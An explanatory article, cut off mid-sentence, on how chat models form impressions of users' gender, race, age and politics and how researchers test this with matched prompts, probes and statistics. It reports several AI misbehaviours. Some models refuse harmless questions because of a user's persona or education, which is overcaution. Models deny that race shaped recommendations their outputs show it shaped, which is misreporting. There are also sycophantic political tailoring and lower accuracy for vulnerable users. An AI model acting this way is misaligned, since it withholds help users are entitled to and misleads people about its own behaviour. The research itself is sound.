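# How conversational AI models form impressions of their users, and how to detect, test and correct them

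## What it means for a model to have an impression of its user

A conversational AI model, or chat model, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers people in ordinary language. Its answers can depend on who seems to be asking. The way people write correlates with their age, nationality, gender, income and politics. A *cue* is anything in a conversation that correlates with a trait of the user without stating it, such as a spelling or a hobby. An *impression* of the user, which researchers also call a *user model*, is the information about the user that a model holds in its internal computations or in saved text and that can affect its answers.

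A model's impression of its user is who the model takes the user to be, even if the model is wrong. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on measuring this impression, which no outside record of the user can show. If a model treats a sixty-year-old as a teenager, the correct reading of its impression is "teenager".

### What the model has to work with

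A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far. To write an answer, the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In a chat, the text so far consists of any instructions from the developer, followed by alternating messages from the user and the model. Each message is a *turn*. The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at once, and its length is limited in practice.

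The context is the model's only source of information about a particular user, unless the user is a public figure it learned about in training. Otherwise, training gives it only general associations, such as which hobbies are common among which kinds of people. An earlier conversation has no effect on the current one unless software copies text from it into the new context.

A model turns incoming tokens into a prediction through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, using the vectors from the layer below. These vectors are the model's *activations*. In the three models that Holmov and colleagues examined, all with seven or eight billion parameters, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. An impression, if there is one, is a pattern across these numbers, and researchers have to search for it because none of the numbers is labelled "gender" or "income".

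### Why training would produce impressions

Nobody has to program a chat model to size up its users. One explanation for why it would happen anyway starts from the task of predicting text. People who hold one belief tend to hold certain others, so a good guess about the author improves the guess about the next word:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{next} \mid a, \text{context})$$

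The sum runs over kinds of author $a$. Training rewards only accuracy on the left-hand side, but a network is more likely to get this right if it computes something like $p(a \mid \text{context})$ as an intermediate step.

Andreas tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia that has three kinds of author. Some believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without authorship labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token. The classifier identified the kind of author correctly 98% of the time, which is about the best accuracy possible. If A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, authors who believe everything will write five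 statements from the same set one time in sixteen, and even the best classifier will mistake them for someone who believes only that set. These authors write a third of the articles, so accuracy can't exceed 47/48, or about 98%. The internal state also affected the output. When Andreas set it to the average for A-believers, the network produced A-statements 89% of the time.

Experiments on real text give similar results, at least for simple traits. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and holding that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

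Both networks model the author of the text they continue, but a chat user is the person the model is writing *to*. The argument extends to users because what people write also depends on their reader. In Portuguese, for example, a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a dialogue in which ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, even while helping to pick clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine ones once the user mentioned wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that a "gender" feature inside the model had flipped, but they conceded that any program with good enough text statistics would behave this way, and that they had no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. Some evidence came a year later, when they and others extracted data related to the user's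 age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of an open-source chat model (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024).

Training on human approval adds a second pressure. After learning to predict text, chat models are usually trained further on comparisons between answers, made by people or by models standing in for them, so that the preferred kind of answer becomes more likely. People tend to like answers that suit their level and agree with their views, so this training rewards using any hint in the context about what the user would like. Taken too far, this leads to *sycophancy*, which is agreement or flattery where the user needed correction. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* reports a chatbot that favored smaller government in its answers after the user claimed to be a conservative man, and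 larger government after the user claimed to be a liberal woman. The answers were fitted to the user, but this doesn't show that approval training was the cause. Text prediction alone might produce the same result, since conversations among conservatives contain a lot of conservative opinion.

### From slots to activations

User modeling predates these systems. The *Preface* to a 1988 journal issue on the subject gives 1978 and 1979 as possible starting years, the later one because of Grundy, a program that recommended novels. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, describes how Grundy filled in a table about each reader. Every entry had a trait, a value, a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000, and the reasons for the entry. When a new user typed the name John Greene, "John" was enough to activate a stereotype called MAN, which included a tolerance for violence and a dislike of romance.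 When he described himself as Jewish, Grundy recorded him as politically liberal and interested in religion. He then turned down a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. Grundy asked him about each of its reasons for suggesting the book, found that the relationship of man to God didn't interest him, and changed the entry.

By the late 1980s researchers had a fairly settled idea of what such a table should hold. Kass and Finin, in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, list goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes, and knowledge or belief. Wahlster, in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models*, uses a definition he had worked out with Alfred Kobsa, in which a user model is a knowledge source containing "explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user" that may matter for the dialogue. A system can use a fact about its user without having a user model, as when a Mr.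 Jones asks what his bonus is and the system answers "40" from a database that lists it.

Today's chat models have no such table. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) contrasts earlier dialogue systems, which extracted facts about the user and stored them in external memory, with current models, which infer characteristics from cues without being asked and hold them in their activations. Grundy also guessed constantly, and on thin evidence, but anyone could open its table, see that "liberal" was inferred from "Jewish", and delete the line.

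The loss of that table matters most when something the user said no longer holds. Wahlster used retractions to distinguish the user model from the record of the dialogue. If a traveller says she doesn't want to take her kids along, then says to forget that, she does, both sentences stay in the record, but the user model should now hold only the second wish. A chat model's context keeps the earlier turns, but the model has no separate entry for the outdated wish that could be deleted. Whether the first sentence still affects the model's impression of her depends on how its layers process the whole transcript each time.

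### Four sources of a tailored answer

*Implicit personalization* is a change in a model's answers caused by cues about the user rather than by anything the user asked for. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, introduce the idea with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" points to an American, for whom the answer is brown; a British user who writes "colour" more likely has a black-and-white ball in mind. In their causal diagram, the model extracts a meaning $s$ from the text and may also infer a background $b$, and the response $Y$ depends on $s$ and perhaps on $b$. Implicit personalization exists if there are two backgrounds for which

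$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b_1)),$$

where $\mathrm{do}$ means setting the background by intervention, and the comparison holds the meaning of the question fixed. The definition passes no verdict. Jin and colleagues count cultural adaptation like the football answer as good for the user, worse help for users from poorer backgrounds as bad, and answers that please believers in misinformation as a mixture.

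$b$ is inside the model, so a user or auditor who has only the text can't see it, and several other things can produce an answer that looks tailored. In an invented example, Tomás uses a chat app whose memory feature has put a note at the top of the context that this user likes short answers. Tomás writes that he has never used a sewing machine, wants to get into clothing design, and wonders what to make first. He mentions neither his name nor his gender. The three-sentence reply recommends a basic machine with few settings, tells him to buy fabric shears and a tape measure, and proposes a wrap skirt he could "wear out with the girls".

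The basic machine comes from a fact the user stated. The shears come from the topic, since anybody asking about sewing would hear about them. The brevity comes from the saved note, or *profile*. Only "with the girls" looks like it comes from a trait the model inferred, namely that Tomás is a woman. The model may have suggested the skirt because it took him for a woman, or because skirts are common in beginners' sewing guides and it would suggest one to any novice.

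Deleting the profile or the sentence about never having sewn would show what each contributes. No deletion can separate the inferred trait from the topic, because the words "clothing design" convey both. A request on another topic can help. If Tomás next asks for a short biography of himself for a cycling club and the model calls him "she", sewing guides become a less likely explanation for the skirt, though an association between words could still explain both results. Topic effects are large enough to take seriously. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), answers to two users differed consistently more when the two had discussed different topics than when they had discussed the same one. Topics also correlate with traits. In one of the study's datasets, white users and non-religious users brought up racism less often than others did.

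A model may also represent stated traits differently from inferred ones. Holmov and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a trait from the model's activations, on conversations into which they had written an explicit cue. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on other conversations of that kind, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. Some of that drop may come from a change in what counted as the right answer, which for natural conversations was the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user. Even so, we can't assume that a detector that works on "I am a woman" will also work on "I'm into clothing design".

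Profiles can hold either kind of trait. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, gave the model summaries of earlier conversations and questionnaire answers, and told it not to speculate further about the person. Its results therefore exclude what it calls second-order personalising, where the model acts on its own inferences. Commercial products don't have to keep the two kinds of trait separate. If Tomás's app saves the guess "she enjoys sewing" after one conversation, it will look like something the user stated in the next.

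### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose Tomás complains that the model has formed the impression that he is a woman and keeps treating him as one despite his corrections. He is making three claims: that the trait can be read from the model, that the model uses it, and that the impression is hard to correct. Any of these claims can be true of a trait while another is false.

Asking a model is an unreliable way to find out whether it represents a trait of its user. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some models retained a user's stated demographics internally but did not name them when asked. Researchers therefore train a probe to predict the trait from the model's activations. The probe's accuracy is weak evidence unless it exceeds the *text-only floor*, the accuracy achievable from the wording alone. For example, a classifier can use the phrase "clothing design" to guess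 a user's gender, whether or not the chat model represents it.

A trait that researchers can read from a model's activations may still have no effect on its answers. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) make this objection to earlier probing work in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They compared film recommendations after *matched conversations*, which are the same except for the cue being tested. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users did so in none. Such a comparison shows whether a cue changes the answer. To show that the cue works through the model's internal impression, researchers have to alter the activations, by adding a direction (*steering*) or removing one (*projection*), and check whether the answer changes.

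Researchers can test whether an impression resists correction by giving the model evidence against it and measuring how much the impression changes. Neplenbroek and colleagues had simulated users state their gender or another trait first, then mention hobbies or foods stereotypical of a different group. For a number of groups, the model's impression followed the stereotype rather than the stated trait. In Tomás's case, an early guess persists despite his later statement. Because the order is reversed, this problem needs a separate experiment. Rich saw a version of it in Grundy. The program gave no formal priority to early inferences, but they still carried more weight because they determined which questions it asked next.

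Some persistence is reasonable. "I'm a man" should make the model almost certain of the user's gender, but a remark about buying a beard trimmer should shift its impression only partly, since the trimmer could be a present. *Entrenchment* means that the impression shifts less than the evidence warrants. A test for it therefore needs a standard for how much the impression should shift, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, provides one.

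## Testing whether answers change with who the user seems to be

A tester can look for an impression without access to a model's activations by writing matched conversations and comparing the answers. Social scientists have long studied discrimination this way. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study by OpenAI, follows an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applicants with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got 50% more callbacks than applicants with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. The OpenAI researchers kept the user's request the same and changed the name stored with it. Repeating a test is easier with a chatbot than with an employer, because a tester can ask it the same question hundreds of times.

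### How to run the test

A chat app proposed a wrap skirt to Tomás, the sewing novice. To find out whether the model suggests different projects to men and women, a tester first has to choose how to convey the user's gender. "I'm a man" is unambiguous, but few people say so before asking about sewing machines, and those who do may want the answer to take it into account. A name or a hobby is closer to ordinary use, and only implied cues like these test for implicit personalization. They are also weaker signals, so if the answers don't change, the model may have missed the cue.

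The tester then writes two versions of the conversation. One user mentions playing rugby on Sundays and the other mentions netball. The two sentences match in length and position, and everything else is identical, including the final question, "What should I make first?" A third version should name a sport that suggests neither gender, because adding any sentence can change an answer. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) asked models who was at fault in personal disputes and found that every kind of cue about the user lowered agreement with the human verdict, by up to seven percentage points. Leaving the cue out doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to guess the race of users who had given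 no hint of it, and two of them answered "white" nearly every time.

Chat models pick their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called *temperature*. The same conversation can therefore produce a skirt once and a cushion cover the next time, and the tester has to compare averages:

$$\Delta = E[m(Y)\mid c_1, q] - E[m(Y)\mid c_2, q]$$

Here $q$ is everything the two conversations share, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the cues, $Y$ is the answer, and $m(Y)$ is a number computed from it, such as 1 if the answer recommends a skirt or dress and 0 if it doesn't. If the model recommends one in a share $p_1$ of $n$ answers to the first user and $p_2$ of $n$ answers to the second, the standard error of the difference is

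$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 50 answers per group, the ten-point gap between shares of 30% and 20% has a standard error of 8.6 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 500 per group, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Even 500 answers can show only that mentioning rugby or netball affects answers to this one question. To support a claim about gender, testers also need to try other cues, wordings and questions, and beyond a certain point these are more useful than further repeats. Weeber and colleagues combined 1,666 questions with five variants of every cue and sampled three answers to each prompt.

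The tester should choose a measure before reading the answers, because any two free-text answers will differ in some way that looks meaningful in hindsight. Yes-or-no answers and salary figures are easy to score, but they don't capture differences in explanation and tone. Free text needs a scoring rule, such as a checklist of facts or a rating by another model.

Most studies make many comparisons, so some will look significant by chance. If the cues have no effect, twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Weeber and colleagues first ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the groups differ, and then compared pairs of groups with the Tukey-Kramer test, which adjusts for the number of pairs. They did this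 for 24 combinations of task and trait for each kind of cue, at a threshold of 1%. When a name in the developer's instructions conveyed the trait, they found a significant difference in 1 of the 24. Chance alone would produce at least one about a fifth of the time if the tests were independent. When the user stated the trait outright, they found differences in 20 of the 24, far more than chance would be expected to produce.

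### Recommendations to users of different races

A request for five neighborhoods has many acceptable answers, so a small influence can change which ones the model picks. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven chat models with such requests. The researchers generated about 120,000 messages from invented users who asked for universities to apply to or neighborhoods to live in and gave details such as test scores or a budget. Some users said nothing about race. Others used a dialect feature, mentioned something stereotypically linked to a racial group, such as a sport or a club, or added "Keep in mind that I am Black" (or white, Hispanic or Asian). The researchers set the temperature to zero and relied on the thousands of different messages for variation. Their measure was the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places,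 based on government statistics.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o's neighborhood recommendations, as the average percentage of residents who share the user's race.

| Cue | White users | Black users | Hispanic users | Asian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 12.5 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Dialect feature | 38.1 | 12.5 | 35.7 | 10.4 |
| Associated activity or place | 41.0 | 19.7 | 41.6 | 14.3 |
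| Stated race | 39.2 | 34.1 | 47.1 | 15.2 |

Dialect barely changed the recommendations here. Stating a race changed them the most, except for white users, who got about the same recommendations whatever they revealed. White users therefore lose nothing by leaving their race out, but users of other races have to state theirs if they want it considered.

The row for associated activities and places is harder to interpret because an optional sentence in the neighborhood requests names an amenity the user wants to live near. If that amenity is a supermarket popular with Korean families, a sensible answer will include neighborhoods with more Asian residents, whatever race the model infers. The university requests had no such sentence, but the cues still affected the recommendations. The share of Black students at the universities GPT-4o recommended to Black users rose from 9.4% with no cue to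 14.0% with an associated activity and 27.6% with stated race.

Kantharuban and colleagues also asked each model, in the next turn, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When a non-white user had stated a race, the models usually answered yes, but when the user had only implied it, they answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. Even when the models answered no, their recommendations to non-white users generally leaned toward the user's own race, compared with those given to users who revealed nothing. In the neighborhoods GPT-4o recommended to Black users before denying any influence, 15.9% of residents were Black on average, against 12.5% with no cue. Some of these denials may be true, since a model could pick a neighborhood for its supermarket without using race, but asking the model can't replace comparing its recommendations with and without the cue.

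### Several cues for one trait

A test for racial bias can give opposite results depending on how the prompts signal the user's race. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, all chosen so that the right answer didn't depend on race or gender. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier dialogue or a plain statement, and compared the answers to Black and white users for each of nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. If the answers depended only on the race the model attributed to the user, cues that conveyed the same race equally well should have had the same effect. An auditor who used only one cue would have found a racial gap in the opposite direction from most cues 32% of the time, and a gender gap in the opposite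 direction 23% of the time.

These reversals are less alarming than they sound, because in a sample this large even tiny gaps can have non-overlapping confidence intervals, and the direction most cues point in isn't necessarily the right one. OLMo-2 had the largest dialect gaps of any model, and they were between 4% and 8%. The result is a bigger problem for auditors, who can't conclude that a model treats Black users differently in general just because it treats a particular set of names differently.

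One reason for the disagreement is that some cues often fail to convey the trait they are meant to signal. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users described as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the list of names, and 10% of those writing in African American English. Another reason is that cues carry information besides the trait. OLMo-2 never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers. Dialect changes the wording of the question itself, so the model may have reacted to the grammar without forming any impression of the person. It may still have formed one, since models don't always state a trait they represent internally. Only an intervention on the activations, like Yan and colleagues', could show whether it did.

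Tonneau et al. and Weeber et al. both recommend using several cues. Tonneau et al. also recommend reporting the result for each cue, along with the range, instead of an average that hides differences between cues.

### Dialect and imperfect pairs

Testing for dialect bias can require carefully matched pairs of text. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), later published in revised form in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. They inserted each version into prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and compared the probabilities that twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, gave to different adjectives. In GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly associated with the African American English versions were "suspicious",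 "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt explicitly named African Americans, the top adjectives were all favorable. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English.

People who write in different dialects also tend to write about different topics, so a test that holds topic constant could understate the harm to speakers of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues therefore repeated the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is more realistic but lets topic vary too. The two versions gave broadly consistent results, so topic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

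Abdullah and Orji (2026) found these associations again in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They took 260 pairs of tweets from the collection Hofmann and colleagues had used, and had a language model produce versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models then assessed the speaker as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the speaker was a prospective tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer. Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties share a nationality, so nationality alone can't explain the more negative adjectives for Pidgin. In both studies, the models judged a person quoted in the prompt, so neither shows how a model treats a *user* who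 writes this way.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open-weight models to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when users wrote in dialect. Users who wrote in dialect also got more negative content on sensitive topics. Haq and Saldías attribute these results to safety training that reacts to explicit identity words.

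Their prompts also differ in tone, which could explain the drop in refusals. The standard request reads "Write a short one-sentence response to this prompt", while the African American English version opens with "Yo" and asks for "a quick lil' one-sentence response", which is friendlier and more casual. The users who state their race also say they are sales executives, which the users writing in dialect don't mention. A casual request in standard English, with no biography, would show how much of the drop comes from tone. Without that comparison, we can't attribute the drop to an impression of the user's race.

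### Changed form and changed facts

Tailored answers can differ in form (tone, length, vocabulary or examples) or in the facts they give. A patient and a pharmacist can get the same facts about a drug in different words, but if only one of them is told about a dangerous interaction, the answers also differ in their facts. A tester has to score form and facts separately, because a measure of overall similarity can't distinguish a simpler explanation from a missing warning.

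Questions with known answers make it easy to see whether a model's accuracy changes with the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of the user before 817 questions that target common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all got fewer of the misconception questions right when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions, GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant.

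Claude refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.6% with no biography. In one refusal, it called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences". The other two models refused these users no more often than usual. Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so refusals account for part of Claude's lower score. Testers should therefore count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. A wrong answer may mislead the user, who can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing.

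These biographies are also unnatural cues. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they generated with a language model were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. People also don't normally introduce themselves at length before asking an exam question. *Who's Asking?* (2025) points out that prompts often use a persona to assign the model a role, so a model may take a biography as a description of the character it should play. That would explain why some of Claude's replies were in mock dialect.

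*Who's Asking?* also examines why unrelated personas make factual answers worse, using 2,000 cases in which adding a persona changed whether the answer was correct. In 565 of them, the answer included a comment that the question didn't fit the persona. In 229, the model withheld information because of the user's presumed intentions, and in 65 it refused a harmless question because of the persona's apparent traits. It was likely to refuse questions from a "skilled safecracker" even on unrelated subjects. These refusals result from treating a trait as evidence of intent. They would be hard to detect in a test that only asked for recommendations, because no recommendation is plainly wrong.

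Models can also give users who claim expertise fewer basic facts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a checklist of seven kinds of fact to compare the advice on quitting smoking that six models gave to twelve kinds of user, who differed in stage of life and claimed expertise. Every model except GPT-5.5 told self-described experts less than it told novices about basics such as prescription medicines, health risks and telephone quit lines.

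Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so a test of correctness would miss the change. It's debatable whether the user loses anything, since a lung specialist doesn't need to hear that smoking is dangerous. But "expert" is a broad claim that the model can't check, and someone who knows the biology of addiction may still not know which medicines need a prescription. Users often hear that giving a model more background gets them better answers, but here it would have given them less information.

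In *ExPerT* (2026), participants at every level of self-reported expertise were more satisfied with answers adapted to their level than with ordinary ones. Satisfaction ratings are little help in checking whether an adapted answer kept the important facts, though, because readers won't notice that a warning is missing if they have never heard of it. Participants also revised their view of their own expertise during a session, upward as they grew familiar with the subject and downward when they met unfamiliar concepts. A cue about expertise at the start of a long conversation may therefore be out of date by the end.

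Some differences in the facts a model gives to different users are appropriate, so a difference in advice is an error only if the correct advice is the same for both users. Weeber and colleagues found that when users stated their age, models told older users to see a doctor over ten percentage points more often than younger ones. Doctors had checked that the correct answers to the medical questions didn't depend on the user's demographics, but the researchers concede that this assumption may sometimes fail. For instance, extreme tiredness with nausea is more likely to be a sign of a heart attack in a woman than in a man.

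### Political views

Political questions often have no agreed answer, and a model can favor one side through what it selects and emphasizes. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. They stored these in custom instructions or ChatGPT's memory feature, without naming a party, and asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended church programs and secure borders to the Republican persona with custom instructions, and universal education, climate action and human rights to the Democratic one. Asked whether Americans should have to register to vote, it said yes to every persona, but with custom instructions it stressed verifying identity to the Republican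 persona and inclusion to the Democratic one.

The weakness of this experiment is that it has only one answer per condition for most questions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured similarity as the number of distinct words two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Similarity averaged 0.24 between answers to the two opposed personas, both stored in memory, and 0.23 between answers to the Republican persona stored in memory and the same persona stored in custom instructions. By this measure, ChatGPT's answers to one persona varied about as much as its answers to two opposed ones. Word overlap is a crude measure that can miss a consistent slant, and border security did appear in two separate answers to the Republican persona with custom instructions. But without repeated answers to the same question under the same conditions, we can't tell how much of the other differences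 between answers is due to chance.

The personas consisted entirely of opinions, so ChatGPT may have extended those opinions to related subjects without treating the user as a Republican. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) can separate these two explanations because it independently varies whether the user discloses a political identity, using nine types from a Pew Research Center typology, and whether the user states an opinion. If the answer changes when the user gives only an identity, the model can't just be agreeing with a stated opinion.

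A model may be able to infer users' politics even if they don't state them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their posts on subjects other than politics. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would get about 0.5. When they used only the posts about which GPT-4o was most confident, it scored 0.69 for users of a debating site and 0.80 for users of Reddit. Posts about religion or economics revealed more about people's politics than posts about sports or fashion. Testers can use this finding to choose cues, since a subject that reveals little about politics makes a poor one. Lee and colleagues asked for the guess directly and never checked whether GPT-4o would answer these people's questions differently, so their results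 aren't evidence of tailoring.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment has one advantage over the larger ones because they used ChatGPT as its customers do. Most of the other studies sent prompts straight to a model, with no account or saved history. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) shows that the same model can answer the same question very differently in that setting than in a logged-in session, and that its answers can also differ markedly between two users' sessions. To learn what a product's users receive, a tester has to repeat the comparison inside the product, using new accounts whose saved information differs only in the cue.

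## Separating the effect of the person from the effect of the topic

Matched conversations keep the topic the same, but real users choose their topics, and their choices correlate with who they are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,011 conversations between people around the world and 21 chat models, and sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. Younger people were more likely to bring up job hunting. If a model gives younger users different advice, it may have formed an impression of their age, or it may only be reacting to the topic.

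Suppose a model recommends asking for a salary of $84,000 after a chat about job hunting and $86,000 after a chat about travel, regardless of who the user is. If 30% of younger users and 10% of older users have been discussing job hunting, and the rest have been discussing travel, the model will recommend an average of $85,400 to younger users and $85,800 to older users. This $400 gap would appear even if the model inferred nothing about anyone's age.

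More generally, let $p_g(t)$ be the share of group $g$ that discusses topic $t$, and $m_g(t)$ the average answer those people get. The gap between two groups is then

$$\sum_t p_1(t)\,[m_1(t)-m_2(t)] \;+\; \sum_t [p_1(t)-p_2(t)]\,m_2(t)$$

The left-hand sum measures differences between people who discussed the same topic, and the right-hand sum measures differences in what the groups talk about. In the salary example, the left-hand sum is zero. A study that compares only group averages measures the total and can't separate the two sums.

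### Real conversations change high-stakes answers

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) followed each PRISM conversation with questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries, as if the same user had gone on to ask them. The right answer wasn't meant to depend on who was asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered yes or no, or named a salary. In some of the five domains, answers to over half the questions differed by a statistically significant amount between Black and white users, or between women and men.

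That figure makes the effect sound larger than it is. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" rather than the answer itself, so a shift too small to change any answer could count. For medicine and law, they also chose the questions each model was least certain about, where answers are easiest to change. With thousands of conversations per question, very small differences become statistically significant. The largest average salary gap was just over $400.

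Their analysis controlled for whether participants were told to discuss their values, something controversial, or anything they liked, but not for the topic they chose. It also included conversations in which users stated their identity, so some of the differences may come from those statements rather than from cues.

### Small gaps between groups, large gaps between conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and two co-authors repeated the experiment to measure the differences and find their causes. They used the PRISM conversations and 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment dataset, whose participants lived in India and the United States. After each conversation, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered 50 questions from each of Kearney and colleagues' five domains. They averaged the answers within each domain, so every conversation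 produced one salary figure and four percentages.

Groups differed significantly in 136 of 240 comparisons. Where they differed on salary, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other domains, the average gap was between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, and the largest was about two questions out of 50. By contrast, two individual conversations could lead to salary recommendations $20,000 apart.

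The $342 and $20,000 gaps aren't quite comparable, because the first is between averages over many conversations, which smooth out individual differences, and the second is from the most extreme pair among thousands. Still, group membership clearly can't explain most of the variation. The direction of the gaps also varies between studies. Kearney and colleagues found that older users got lower salary recommendations, while Neplenbroek and Sarti's team found slightly lower ones for younger users. The two studies used different models but many of the same conversations.

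### How much a model can infer from one conversation

A model can't tailor its advice to a trait it hasn't detected. The researchers therefore asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model than the other three, to guess seven traits of each PRISM participant. Its guesses were more accurate than always choosing the most common answer for only two traits, gender (59% against 50%) and English proficiency (70% against 59%). It was right about ethnicity 68% of the time, but always guessing "white" would have been right 73% of the time. It never guessed that anyone was 55 or older.

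The team also trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma and Llama. With all groups included, the best probes scored about 0.4 on an F1 measure that gives rare groups the same weight as common ones. With two groups of equal size, such as men and women, they reached about 0.7, which is low but above the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing. The team reported no text-only baseline for comparison. They left out Qwen for lack of computing power, although its answers differed between groups most often.

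PRISM conversations are also short, at 3.4 turns on average. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, excluding messages in which they stated their demographics. It scored 0.76 for gender, against 0.52 for always guessing "male", and 0.86 for country, against 0.26 for always guessing the most common one. A model can therefore infer traits from months of chats even though one short chat reveals little, and products that remember earlier conversations give the model much more than one chat. Zaman and Garimella asked for the guesses directly, so their result doesn't show that a model makes them unprompted.

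Synthetic conversations make inferring users' traits look easier than it is. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probes predicted users' traits very accurately, but from conversations that a model had written to fit those traits. To compare simulated users with real ones, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants for new conversations and had GPT-4o play each of them in a parallel set. An automated grader scored both sets on a ten-point scale. The simulated users averaged 3.62 for repeating details from their own demographic profile, compared with 1.36 for the real people, and 2.27 for naturalness, compared with 7.28.

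The simulated users also favored stock debates such as universal basic income, while only the real people raised abortion or immigration to the UK. The simulated conversations resembled one another much more than the real ones did, and the simulated users were wordier and easier to satisfy, according to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026). A test with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how well a model can identify people. It may also understate how much the topic matters, because the topics vary less.

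### What predicts the answers

To find out what does drive the differences, Neplenbroek and Sarti's team described every conversation by its topic, emotions, politeness, readability, length and vocabulary, along with the user's self-reported traits. They then used regression to predict the average answer $y_i$ after each conversation $i$. Their main method, ElasticNet, picks the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimize

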